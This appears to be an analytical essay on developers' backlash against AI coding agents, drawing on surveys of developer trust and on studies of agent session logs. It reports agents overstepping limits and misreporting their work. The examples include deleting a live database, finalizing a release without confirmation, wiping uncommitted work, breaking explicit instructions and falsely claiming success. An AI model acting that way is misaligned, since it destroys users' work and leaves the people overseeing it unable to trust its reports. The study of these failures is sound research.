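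Wrong code was a separate complaint. In March 2025, Willison argued that invented functions are among the less dangerous mistakes because the program fails as soon as someone runs it. He worried more about mistakes that running the code does not immediately expose. In December, Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) compared language models with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler must preserve the meaning of the code it translates, and any unintended change of meaning is a bug in the compiler. Language models offer no such guarantee, though enthusiasts sometimes treat them as the next step after compilers. One developer told Quartz that using the tools was like having "a very enthusiastic intern who types really fast" without understanding the work, an objection to the lack of understanding rather than to the enthusiasm.

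Some of the examples behind the security complaints were weak. Tea, an app on which women shared information about men they had dated, left 72,000 sensitive images in an unsecured database. Will Wilson, of the software-testing company Antithesis, told Sullivan that AI had probably written the faulty code, since the facts resembled so many other cases. He was guessing from a pattern, and he admitted that his company profits from such worries. An agent can also build an insecure database without exceeding its instructions, if the person who asked for it never mentioned security.

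Wilson called this the "evil genie" problem, in which a tool fulfils an incomplete request in the worst possible way. It is almost the opposite of overeagerness, because the tool leaves out things the user took for granted. Telling an agent to do only what the prompt says would restrain overeagerness but might make the evil genie problem worse.

His other category, "toxic waste", was code that nobody can explain. Anyone who has to repair it months later must work out its purpose from scratch, which may take longer than writing the code would have. Hays thought that as projects grow, the tools hit a "complexity ceiling" and start to break more than they fix.

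Critics also worried about people's skills and careers. Scientific American raised the concern that junior developers who rely heavily on AI may find it harder to write code themselves and to finish what the AI started. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), by someone who works at an AI company and uses AI every day, describes people who hesitate to invest in their careers because a machine may soon do their jobs. It also describes managers who set quotas for AI-generated code and threaten poor performance reviews. Dash (2025) had attacked such mandates the previous April in *"AI-first" is the new Return To Office*, sarcastically calling them a great idea for executives who think nobody at their company is great at their work.

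Mandates to use AI can make people waste effort even when the agent does exactly what it is told. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a report that an engineer had given to Nik Suresh, a consultant and blogger. The engineer's employer ranked staff by AI use. To keep the job, the engineer had the AI rewrite a copy of the company's code in another programming language while doing something else.

| Objection | If agents did exactly as told |
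|---|---|
| Unrequested changes | Disappears |
| Wrong code | Remains |
| Insecure code | Mostly remains, since users forget to ask for security |
| Code nobody understands | Remains, though there would be less of it |
| Loss of skill | Remains, and could grow if people delegated more |
| Pressure from managers | Remains |

Most kinds of criticism would therefore remain even if coding agents were never overeager. The table gives each kind one row regardless of how many people cared about it, so it doesn't show that overeagerness accounts for only a sixth of the discontent.

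Counting the essays wouldn't show how common each view was among developers. It would measure how much attention the subject got, and would leave out developers who used Cursor and posted nothing. The people who write essays have strong opinions, and editors like stories about a trend going wrong. Even the critics' evidence tends to come to them because they are critics. Suresh writes that engineering teams email him when their company goes "AI first", and Wilson meets customers who come to him because they cannot control what their developers are doing.

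### The defence

The most widely discussed defence was Thomas Ptacek's essay *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, published in June 2025. It drew 695 comments on the forum Hacker News in two hours, according to Willison (2025), who quoted from it approvingly. Ptacek, a developer at the hosting company Fly.io, began by observing that most code on most projects is tedious. Daring Fireball's *Thomas Ptacek* (2025) quotes his argument that an LLM can write much of this code, looks things up for itself and never tires. He adds that it helps people start projects they would otherwise put off for years.

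He answered worries about bad code by writing that developers have always been responsible for what they merge into a project, whether or not an LLM produced it. He added that reading other people's code is part of the job, and that anyone who can't digest the repetitive code a model writes has a "skills issue".

Other defenders described ways to make the agent's mistakes easier to catch. Crawshaw, in *How I program with Agents*, compared a chatbot without tools to a programmer at a whiteboard, who has to remember every function and cannot run anything. An agent can call the compiler, read the errors, search the existing files, change several of them and run the tests repeatedly before a person sees the result. This is a strong reply to complaints about wrong code but a weaker one to complaints about agents exceeding their task, because the agent in the parse_date example changed the invoicing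 code in response to a failed test.

The usual remedy for unrequested edits is version control, software that keeps a history of a project's saved states. A developer commits all their work before starting the agent, as one of the Cursor users had learned to do, and can then take a few seconds to keep the edit to dates.py and discard the one to the settings file. When the developer also uses small tasks and good tests, many unrequested edits are only a nuisance.

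But developers have to notice an unwanted edit before they can undo it, which means reading the diff. Wanted and unwanted changes may also depend on each other within a function, so that removing one breaks the other. Version control restores only the files it tracks. Developers normally keep passwords and keys out of it for security, so it would probably not have saved the .env.old file in Qu and colleagues' example. It doesn't cover a live database like Lemkin's either.

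Ptacek had a better answer for those cases: "No LLM has any of access to prod here," meaning his company's live systems. Suresh quotes the line with approval in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, a furious rebuttal on Ludicity. Willison had made a similar point for beginners in March, when he praised Claude Artifacts, an Anthropic feature that runs generated code in a locked-down page with no network access. Both restrictions work whether or not the model follows instructions.

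Suresh attacked other parts of Ptacek's essay. Ptacek had written that anyone who tried and failed to use an LLM for code six months earlier was not doing what serious users now did. Suresh replied that the enthusiasts had sounded just as sure six months earlier, and asked why he should believe them now. He watched videos of people programming with AI and thought it looked useful for many tedious problems but nowhere near ten times faster than his own work. He also pointed to Ptacek's concession that executives who mandate LLMs are following a "bad strategy", and asked what this implied about the executives.

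The rebuttal contains a small example of overreach that neither man made much of. Nat Bennett, a programmer whom Suresh respects, told him that an AI tool had fixed the biggest performance problem in an application after a couple of sentences of instruction, but had also "made an insane decision about exceptions at the same time". The episode still counted as a success because Bennett knew how to solve the original problem and could recognize the strange decision, which someone without that knowledge would have missed.

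The main weakness of the appeal to responsibility is that it works only for people who can read the code and have time to do so. Anton Osika, the head of Lovable, which sells an app-building tool to people who don't program, told Sullivan that all code should be reviewed before publication, whoever wrote it. Many of his customers cannot do that. The duty is reasonable for professionals, but a tool can overwhelm them by producing code much faster than a colleague would, even if each piece is no worse than the "chaos" human developers produce on a deadline, to which Ptacek compared LLM code.

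### "Agentic engineering" in 2026

In February 2026 Willison added a note to his "vibe engineering" post saying that "Agentic Engineering" seemed to be winning as the name for the careful version of the practice. His *Agentic Engineering Patterns* treats the ability to run code as the feature that makes such work possible, because an agent can then keep revising until the program demonstrably works. People still have to decide what to build and weigh the trade-offs between solutions. Osmani said the emphasis is on review, testing and guardrails because models invent plausible code. Running the code exposes many errors, but existing tests miss some logical mistakes.

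Little of this advice was new. Willison and Karpathy had both described much the same practice in the first half of 2025, before it had its own name. With the new name, professionals could praise what they were already doing without the embarrassment that had become associated with "vibe coding".

Karpathy called the agents' output slop in October 2025 but soon changed his mind about their reliability. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes an interview with the investment firm Sequoia in which he says that the latest models crossed a threshold over the December break and that he "can't remember the last time I corrected it". He says he trusted the system more and more, "And then I was vibe coding." By March 2026 he was saying on a podcast, according to the notes in *The End of Coding*, that he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

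His reversal supports Ptacek's claim that experience with these tools goes out of date within months. It also supports Suresh, since in October 2025, four months after Ptacek's essay, one of the field's best-known programmers still found that agents hindered more than they helped on demanding work. But this is one person's account of several models and probably several kinds of project, so we can't tell from it whether the agents had become better at staying within a request or only at writing code.

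In May 2026, Willison admitted that he no longer reviewed all the code his agents wrote, which undercut the new name. Clauday's *Simon Willison Admits Vibe Coding and Agentic Engineering Have Merged*, a digest with a blunter title than Willison's own, reports that he compares Claude Code to a service such as Amazon's cloud or the payment company Stripe, which developers rely on without seeing its code. He expects Claude Code to get routine components right.

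The comparison has some force, since nobody reads all the code they depend on and a good record is a sensible reason for trust. But Stripe maintains its own software and tells customers how it should behave, whereas users have to maintain the code an agent writes for them. The record also covers only what the user checks. Even after a hundred components have worked, Willison has little evidence about whether the agent also edited something else, because those edits would appear in the diff, which he no longer reads in full. As people read less, complaints about unrequested changes could therefore fall even if agents make them as often as before.

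In August 2025, Cendyne (2025) declared in *Vibe Coding's Hype for non-developers is over* that "2025's AI Tech cannot write software on its own". By late 2026, Willison (2026) was quoting the makers of Spawn, a product for building games with AI, who said that their agents "change the live code directly and ship to production hourly", at a cost of more than $3 million a month. By the company's account, its agents have the access to live systems that Ptacek had refused to give agents, and they work at a pace at which people could hardly read every change. The account doesn't establish how good the software is.

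Others kept to the older limits. In *Vibe Coding* (May 2026), Martin Fowler still recommended vibe coding only for disposable software with a small audience.

The engineer Charity Majors made the best case for each side in June 2026, in an essay that Willison (2026) quoted. She thought the enthusiasts were right that teams working intensively with AI were making real leaps, and that a company that waited could go out of business first. She also thought the sceptics were right to worry about teams that ship code faster than engineers can read it, in areas where nobody knows the whole system. The enthusiasts' argument is strongest where a competitor really is that much faster. Majors reported seeing this, but others would have to measure it. The sceptics' argument applies whenever there is more code than people can understand, even if the agents do as they are told. Better tests reduce that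 danger but don't remove it, because someone has to know what to test.

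## What surveys found about developers' trust

Surveys can reach developers who used an agent all year and never posted about it. The best-known figures on falling trust come from the yearly survey that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run since 2011. In the 2025 survey, more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools than trusted it, the reverse of the year before (Stack Overflow, 2025).

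### The 2025 results

The survey ran from 29 May to 23 June 2025 and received 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Many respondents skipped questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Subject | Core of the wording | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" | 33,244 | 33% trust, 46% distrust |
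| Attitude | "How favorable is your stance on using AI tools" | 33,412 | 60% favourable, 20% unfavourable |
| Frustrations | "which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" | 31,476 | 66% answers "almost right, but not quite"; 45% slower debugging |
| Vibe coding | "is 'vibe coding' part of your professional development work?" | 26,564 | 72% no, a further 5% emphatically no |
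| Agents | "Are you using AI agents in your work" | 31,877 | 31% yes, at least occasionally |

Trust in the output fell by 10 points from 43% in 2024, and distrust rose by 15 points from 31%, while the neutral group shrank. Favourable views fell from over 70% to 60%. If the respondents were a random sample, chance would move a percentage by only about half a point with this many answers, so it can't explain changes of this size.

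Many articles put trust at 29% instead of 33%, including the blog post in which Stack Overflow presented the results, which described a fall from 40%. A Stack Overflow page for business leaders quotes both 29% and 33% within a few lines. The lower figure probably leaves out the most trusting respondents. In 2025, 29.6% of respondents "somewhat" trusted the output and 3.1% "highly" trusted it, which together make 33%. The first group alone gives 29% if the decimal is dropped instead of rounded. The same omission would explain why trust in 2024 appears as 40% in some places and 43% in others. Trust fell 10 points if both years include the most trusting group (43% to 33%) and 11 if neither does (40% to 29%), so reporting a fall from 43% to 29% exaggerates the decline.

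The "all time" in the title of Stack Overflow's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), covers only three surveys, because the company first asked about AI tools in 2023.

Stack Overflow's summaries contain other errors. The blog post swaps the percentages for the two main frustrations, giving 45% for answers that are almost right and 66% for extra time spent fixing them. The results page says that the share of professional developers who think AI tools struggle with complex tasks fell from 35% to 29%. In the figures printed beneath, 29% is the share who think the tools handle such tasks well, and 41% call them bad or very poor, so the summary makes a poor result look like an improvement.

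#### Did users lose trust, or did more non-users answer?

About a fifth of the answers to the 2025 trust question came from people who didn't use AI tools, unless thousands of users answered it but skipped a separate question about use. Of the 33,662 people who answered the question about use, 78.5%, or about 26,400, used AI tools, while 33,244 people answered the trust question.

The overall result is an average of the two groups:

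$$t_{\text{all}} = u\,t_{\text{users}} + (1-u)\,t_{\text{non-users}}$$

About 79% of respondents used AI, and 32.7% of all respondents trusted its output. If no non-users trusted the output, trust among users would be about 41%. If all non-users distrusted it, distrust among users would be about 31%. These extremes are very close to the 2024 results of 43% and 31%. So if Stack Overflow put the 2024 question only to people who used AI, much of the apparent fall in trust could come from adding people who had never trusted the tools enough to use them.

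The extremes are unlikely, since some non-users probably had no strong opinion. The 33% and 46% are correct for everyone who answered, but they don't show how far trust fell among people who used the tools, and a backlash against agents requires at least some users to have lost trust. The fall in favourable views has the same limitation, because non-users answered that question too.

### Could unrequested changes have caused the fall?

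Stack Overflow's survey closed on 23 June 2025, more than three weeks before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, so the deletion cannot have lowered the trust that the survey recorded. Readers met the two stories together because Stack Overflow issued its press release on 29 July, eleven days after Lemkin discovered the deletion.

The complaints about Claude 3.7 began in February, early enough to have contributed. To explain the whole fall by themselves, though, they would have needed an enormous effect. Only 31% of respondents used agents. If nobody else had changed their mind, a 10-point fall across the whole sample would require trust among agent users to drop by

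$$\frac{10}{0.31} \approx 32 \text{ points}$$

and the 15-point rise in distrust would require a swing of about 48 points. Such a collapse would sit oddly with the other answers. Of the 12,823 people who rated the effects of agents, 69% agreed that agents had increased their productivity. Second-hand stories could have put off developers who had never run an agent, but the spring's complaints were mostly on a forum for users of one editor.

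The link is even harder to find because the trust question was about the accuracy of the output. In the parse_date example, the agent that edited a settings file also fixed the date bug and got the tests to pass, so its output was accurate in the ordinary sense. One developer might rate its output as fully accurate and still refuse to leave it unsupervised, while another might give a lower rating out of annoyance about the settings file. The survey provides no way to distinguish these developers from those who had received wrong code.

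In the question about frustrations, developers could report unrequested changes only by writing in an answer, which about 11.6% of those who answered did, or some 3,650 people. Even if all of them had complained about unrequested changes, which is very unlikely, they would be far fewer than the 66% who ticked "almost right". However, people tick a box more readily than they type a reply, and some who had suffered unrequested edits may have ticked "almost right", since it also describes a correct fix with a few stray edits.

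Stack Overflow also asked for reactions to six statements about agents. Of the 28,930 respondents, 87% were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information and 81% about security and privacy. The other four statements covered integration with existing tools, the effort of learning, company rules and cost, so none covered agents doing more than they should. Most of the concern came from people who did not use agents at work, since they made up at least two-thirds of these respondents.

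The vibe coding result cannot show a decline, though it is sometimes cited as a sign of rejection, because the term was only four months old and there was no earlier figure to compare it with. People answered in their own words, and Stack Overflow sorted the replies into categories. Only 2% fell into the category "I have tried it", so most of the people who said no may never have started, whereas a backlash would show up as people stopping. Age made almost no difference, with plain "no" answers ranging only from 71% to 73% across groups from the youngest to people in their early sixties.

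A better test is possible because Stack Overflow releases each respondent's answers without names. If overeager agents were the main cause of distrust, daily agent users should distrust AI more than people with similar experience who use only autocomplete. But people who already like AI are more likely to take up agents, so finding more distrust among agent users would be strong evidence, while finding less would be hard to interpret.

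### How use and distrust can rise together

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Many of these developers didn't trust the tools, but a tool can be worth using even when its output has to be checked. Someone who rejects half of an autocomplete tool's suggestions may still save time, because a bad one takes only a second or two to dismiss. In the 2025 survey, 69% of the people who rated agents credited them with higher productivity, and about 38% credited them with better code.

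Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI in the first year, and 43% of them, about 27 people, trust it. The next year 79 use it. If only three of the 17 newcomers trust it, trust among users falls to 30 out of 79, or 38%. The early users trust it as much as before, but the group now includes people who joined late because they had doubts or because their employer insisted. The figure for newcomers is invented, and the example accounts for only half of a ten-point fall.

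Experience could also affect trust. Developers who move from small scripts to a large, old codebase will encounter more mistakes even if the tools improve, and the trust question doesn't specify the kind of task.

At any one time, though, heavier users tend to trust the tools more. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Daily use may build trust, or people who already trust the tools may use them more often. Either way, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that developers lose trust in AI as they use it more.

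#### Who takes the survey

Self-selection could push the results in the same direction. The survey mainly reaches people who still follow Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of people reported visiting the site less for simple questions, now that AI can answer many of them. Developers who are happy with AI's answers have little reason to return and may never see the survey, while those who find the answers unreliable may keep visiting. If enough satisfied AI users leave, measured trust will fall even if no developer trusts AI less than before.

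The number of responses dropped from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Such a loss could explain the drop, but people also skip surveys because they are busy or tired of them. A large sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

### Whether trust recovered in 2026

The next survey ran from 23 June to 5 August 2026, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Stack Overflow had changed both the question and the answer choices, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

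The survey now asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", dropping the word "accuracy" and adding agents. The 14,304 respondents chose among six statements instead of using a scale from high trust to high distrust.

- 48.0% trusted the output when they could easily verify it.
- 16.3% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk work.
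- 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks.
- 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 0.5% were not sure or did not use AI.

The 87% combines every answer that begins with "I trust it". A developer who checks all of an agent's code and therefore chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could choose the first statement in 2026 without changing their mind. Those who trust AI for many tasks total 23%. The 31% given for 2025 is also puzzling, because it matches neither the 33% nor the 29% that Stack Overflow previously published.

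TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* cited the same survey as evidence of "growing distrust in AI". The new answers can't support that claim either, because there are no comparable answers from the year before.

Answers to the question about attitudes changed less. In 2026, 62% of respondents were favourable, up from 60%, as were 71% of daily users. Very favourable views rose from 23% to 32%. Unfavourable views also rose slightly, from 20% to about 22%, so fewer respondents were in between.

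This small recovery may not be real, because the group who answered seems to have changed. TechRadar reports that 17.2% of developers used no AI tools. That leaves about 14,460 of the 17,464 people who answered the question on use, which is close to the 14,428 who answered the question on attitudes. Stack Overflow calls the 62% a share of all respondents, but the similar numbers suggest that it asked only AI users about their attitudes. In 2025, non-users had answered that question too.

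If users in 2025 liked AI at least as much as non-users did, at least 60% of users were favourable, and as many as 76% were if no non-user was. The 2026 result of 62% among users is therefore a gain of at most two points and could be a fall of as many as 14. Stack Overflow could settle this by publishing the 2025 result for users alone.

Restricting the comparison to professionals is also a problem because Stack Overflow stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). For 2026, Our World in Data instead counts people who write code as a primary part of their job, who may be a somewhat different group.

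#### The April 2026 survey on agents

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) offers a closer comparison because it reports on a shorter "pulse" survey that repeated some of the statements about agents. About 1,100 developers and other professionals answered it in late April 2026. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. Again assuming a random sample, the margin of error for 1,100 answers is about three points, so either drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

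Over the same period, the share of respondents who used agents rose from 31% to 59%. Perhaps users had always worried less than non-users, and concern fell only because there were more of them. We can work out how large the difference between the groups would have to be. If *a* is the share of agent users with strong accuracy concerns and *b* the share of non-users, and neither changes over the year, then

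$$0.31a + 0.69b = 0.57, \qquad 0.59a + 0.41b = 0.47$$

The solution is *a* ≈ 32% and *b* ≈ 68%, so non-users would have to be more than twice as likely as users to have strong concerns. Stack Overflow reports that concerns "diminish a bit" among daily users, which sounds like a much smaller gap. Some people in at least one group had therefore probably become less worried about accuracy. This is the best survey evidence on how opinion changed after 2025, and it goes against a deepening backlash. However, it covers worries about the accuracy of agents' information, not about unrequested changes.

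The summer 2026 survey could have captured a reaction to overeager agents that the previous survey had missed, because reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files and databases appeared in July, while the survey was still open. But respondents could only choose a statement such as "I do not trust it for most work tasks", so the results did not separate people who had just lost a database from people who had never got a working function out of a chatbot.

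### Surveys from other companies

Stack Overflow sells human-verified technical knowledge to businesses, so it benefits from distrust of AI output. The companies behind the other large surveys have interests of their own. Sonar, which sells software for checking code quality, produced a much more alarming figure in January 2026. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey, reports that 96% of the more than 1,100 developers surveyed, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year, did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly.

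Most of the difference between the two surveys comes from the word "fully" in Sonar's headline. Only 4% of Sonar's respondents fully trusted the code, close to the 3% of Stack Overflow's 2025 respondents who said they "highly" trusted AI output. Sonar's headline groups everyone else together, including people who trust the code fairly well but would still want to test it, as they probably would a colleague's.

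Sonar's questions about behaviour are more useful. About 38% of respondents found AI-written code more work to review than a person's. Only 48% said they always check AI output before committing it, although 61% said AI often produces code that looks right but isn't reliable. So distrust doesn't necessarily lead people to check more. Sonar has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for checking code, but the conclusion also fits Willison's account of his own habits.

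A survey of developers who use Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on blockchains, gave results close to Stack Overflow's. In 2025, 88% of them used AI tools at least monthly. Although errors in such programs can lose money irreversibly, 45% distrusted the tools' output, almost the same share as the 46% in Stack Overflow's general survey.

A State of Devs survey, which collected 5,463 responses between July and September 2026, shows how much results depend on who responds and which answers are offered. *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), a French article on the results, describes opinion about AI as polarized, with 49% positive and 42% negative, though the counts it prints work out at about 50% and 39%. Stack Overflow found 62% favourable and 22% unfavourable at almost the same time. The gap between the two surveys is several times larger than the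 two-point change that Stack Overflow presented as a rise in favourable opinion.

JetBrains, which makes code editors and its own AI tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025, also before the Replit deletion. According to JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), the company weighted the results by respondents' country, employment, programming languages and use of its products. Weighting corrects known imbalances, for example by making each German's answer count for less if a survey has too many Germans. It can't correct for differences in attitude between people who answer and otherwise similar people who don't. JetBrains acknowledges that its own customers may have been more likely to respond.

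In JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' fears centred on losing control, along with code quality, reliability, security and their sense of competence as professionals. "Losing control" is closer to overeagerness than anything in Stack Overflow's lists. But the phrase could cover a developer whose agent rewrites a settings file, one who can no longer follow the code, or one whose manager has imposed a quota for AI use.

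In *Survey Questions* (2025), the questionnaire behind its report on AI-assisted development, Google's DORA research programme asks respondents to rate how far they have adjusted the default behaviour of their main AI tool beyond its simple presets. Examples include how much it writes, the persona it adopts and how it reasons. The question measures the effort users put into controlling the tool, but not what they wanted to control. A Cursor user who had written rules against unrequested edits might well report a lot of adjustment, but so might someone who had only asked for shorter replies.

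IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news article about JetBrains' 2026 report on its survey of 28,945 developers, reports that 76% of regular AI users coded faster and 73% were more productive overall. But 58% of developers had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. The more experienced developers may be better at spotting faults, or may write better code themselves.

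## What session logs show about unrequested changes

Some developers publish full logs of their sessions with coding agents alongside their code. These logs include requests that went smoothly as well as ones that ended in complaints, so researchers can compare how often users objected to unrequested changes, wrong code and false claims of success. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest such comparison, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, the online folders that hold a project's code and history.

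### From raw logs to 16,118 episodes

The logs came from two recording tools, SpecStory and Entire. SpecStory saves conversations with an agent as text files in the project folder, and some developers upload these to GitHub with the rest of their work. Tang and colleagues collected 14,789 such sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions came from SWE-chat, a dataset that Stanford University researchers built from the logs of developers who had installed Entire. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and the rest used command-line agents, mainly Claude Code.

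The researchers looked for what they call misalignment, a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find and sort the episodes.

1. The model read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every breakdown it found, with quotations from the conversation. This produced 29,896 records.
2. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each record. It rejected 13,778 and kept 16,118.
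3. The model then labelled each remaining episode by type, cause, damage and outcome. An episode could have more than one type.

The researchers added the second pass after reading 100 of the raw records. The model had flagged some actions that no developer had complained about. It had also flagged agents for not doing things they might have done outside the visible chat, since many tools don't log every file edit.

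Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes that passed and judged about 93% of them genuine. In 30 complete sessions, reviewers scored how fully the model had captured the valid episodes, and the average was 1.77 out of 2. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, found about as many episodes as GPT-5.4 in a sample of 500 sessions, with 362 against 340. The total therefore looks fairly solid, but the labels are less reliable, so the number of episodes of any one type is approximate. On a sample of 100 episodes, two researchers agreed with each other on the labels 83% of the time, and the model matched their final answers 81% of the time. When the team asked the model to label each aspect separately instead of all together, the agreement between its two answers on type was only 0.75.

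### Overreach and broken instructions

In the most common type of episode, the agent violated an explicit instruction. "Self-initiated overreach", which is close to what Qu and colleagues call overeagerness, was the sixth most common of the seven types.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 6,178 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 4,344 |
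| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 3,639 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 2,872 |
| Misdiagnosed the code or the problem | 11.56% | 1,863 |
| Overreached on its own initiative | 10.20% | 1,644 |
| Botched a command or tool call | 2.87% | 463 |

The 1,644 overreach episodes amount to about one for every 12 or 13 sessions. They usually took one of two forms, both familiar from the Cursor threads of early 2025. Some agents treated a question as an order. In one session, a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed landscape was a mistake and changed the shape of the slides instead of explaining. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be landscape, and the change had to be undone. Other agents widened a narrow task by adding infrastructure or redesigning parts of the program that the developer hadn't mentioned.

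About 39% of the overreach episodes, including the one with the slides, also count as misreadings of what the developer wanted. Cursor's Ask mode, which prevents edits, would have protected the slides despite the misreading.

Overreach and broken instructions can overlap. One agent, instructed to make a minimal change so that a single database column could hold empty values, expanded this into a full migration, a multi-step procedure for restructuring a database. The episode appears under broken instructions, but most developers would also call it overreach. Other agents broke an instruction by doing too little on their own, such as those that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop asking. The share of episodes in which agents did too much is therefore probably above 10% but well below 48.5%, the sum of the two categories.

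These figures also leave out overreach that nobody complained about. About 15% of the records rejected in the second pass, or some 2,060, described an unrequested action to which the developer had not visibly objected, more than the 1,644 records that the researchers kept. Some of the developers who didn't object may have welcomed the extra work, and others may not have noticed it. Even the 2,060 is incomplete, because the researchers instructed the model in the first pass not to record refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) that an agent had started on its own. The 1,644 is therefore an estimate of how often developers objected to overreach, which is useful for studying a backlash but doesn't show how often agents overreached.

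### What the episodes cost developers

The model labeled 90.50% of episodes as causing the developer only wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% (1,361 episodes) involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07% (11 episodes) involved damage that was hard to reverse.

The model's instructions define the mildest category, whose label includes the word "trust," as cases in which the developer spent meaningful attention on misleading output and nothing was damaged. Nobody asked the developers whether they trusted the agent less afterwards, so the 90.50% figure doesn't show how many did.

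The boundary between lost effort and damage is also uncertain. By definition, an unwanted change should count as damage if the agent applied it to the project. Yet the model recorded only 1,372 cases of damage, fewer than the cases of overreach, and about half of the damage cases involved faulty code. Either many of the overreaching agents only proposed their changes, or the model labeled applied changes as lost effort. The researchers found that labels from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 differed mainly on this boundary.

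In most of the 11 severe cases, the agent exceeded its explicit authorization. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. In a third case, the developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent's configuration change replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed existing users' data. The agent's later changes would have deleted the store again. The model labelled this as breaking an instruction, but none of the published quotations contains an earlier order to preserve the accounts. According to the accompanying description, the agent should have inferred the limit once the loss was apparent. The case fits the definition of an overeager action at least as well.

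Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, such as a live service, which version control can't restore. In about three-quarters of the easily reversed cases, the damage was limited to the code or task at hand.

The logs show a clear resolution for only 1,504 episodes, partly because people seldom tell an agent that a problem has gone away. In 91% of these episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pointed it out, and in only 3% did it correct itself unprompted. Developers took over in 13% of overreach episodes, a higher rate than for any other type. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to an agent what to put back.

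### The trend from February 2025 to April 2026

Developers objected less often as time went on. Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of misalignment episodes per user message and found that it fell by 0.000264 a day. Over the 453 days from the start of February 2025 to the end of April 2026, this adds up to

$$0.000264 \times 453 \approx 0.12$$

or 12 fewer episodes per 100 messages. That is a large drop, since the averages for the whole period were about 13 per 100 messages in editors and 5 on the command line.

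Some of the drop probably happened because command-line sessions became more common later in the period. But if everyone had switched from an editor to the command line and the rate for each had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only about 8 per 100 messages. If the straight line is a fair description, something else must have contributed. Agents may have improved, or developers may have become better at using them. Developers may also have been reading less of the output, as in Willison's case, and so finding less to object to.

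Overreach also made up a smaller share of the remaining episodes over time, as did faulty code and misdiagnosis, while the shares of broken instructions and false reports rose. Tang and colleagues report that these changes went in the same direction in editors and on the command line, so the growth of command-line use can't explain them.

Objections to overreach became rarer per message, because both the total rate of objections and overreach's share of them fell. Objections to broken instructions made up a larger share than before, so they became rarer only if the fall in the total rate outweighed that increase. If the total rate halved while their share rose from 30% to 45%, for example, there would still be a quarter fewer of them per message. A developer might nonetheless think agents had become worse at following rules, because broken instructions would account for more of the remaining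 problems.

Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents more for writing working code than for following a user's rules, because automated tests can check whether code works. Another possibility is that developers wrote more rules as they gained experience, which gave agents more rules to break.

These results are consistent with a burst of overreach in early 2025 that later eased, but not with overreach that kept growing until developers turned against agents. The logs begin to cover this period in the month when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the researchers could not break their results down by model because SpecStory's files don't record which one a developer was using.

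### Pushback and discarded code in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stanford dataset that supplied part of these logs. The dataset has kept growing, and its September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. The Entire tool links each session to the commits it produced and tracks which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote, so the researchers could see what happened to the code as well as what people said about it.

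In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back or interrupted in about half of all turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. They objected after the agent had finished in 45.7% of turns and stopped it while it was working in 4.5%. One user had asked for an update to a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

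Users often interrupted the agent just before it began to make changes. Claude Code has a planning mode, which the agent exits when it is ready to act. These exits make up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users who read a plan can stop an unwanted change before the agent makes it, which takes less effort than finding it in a diff.

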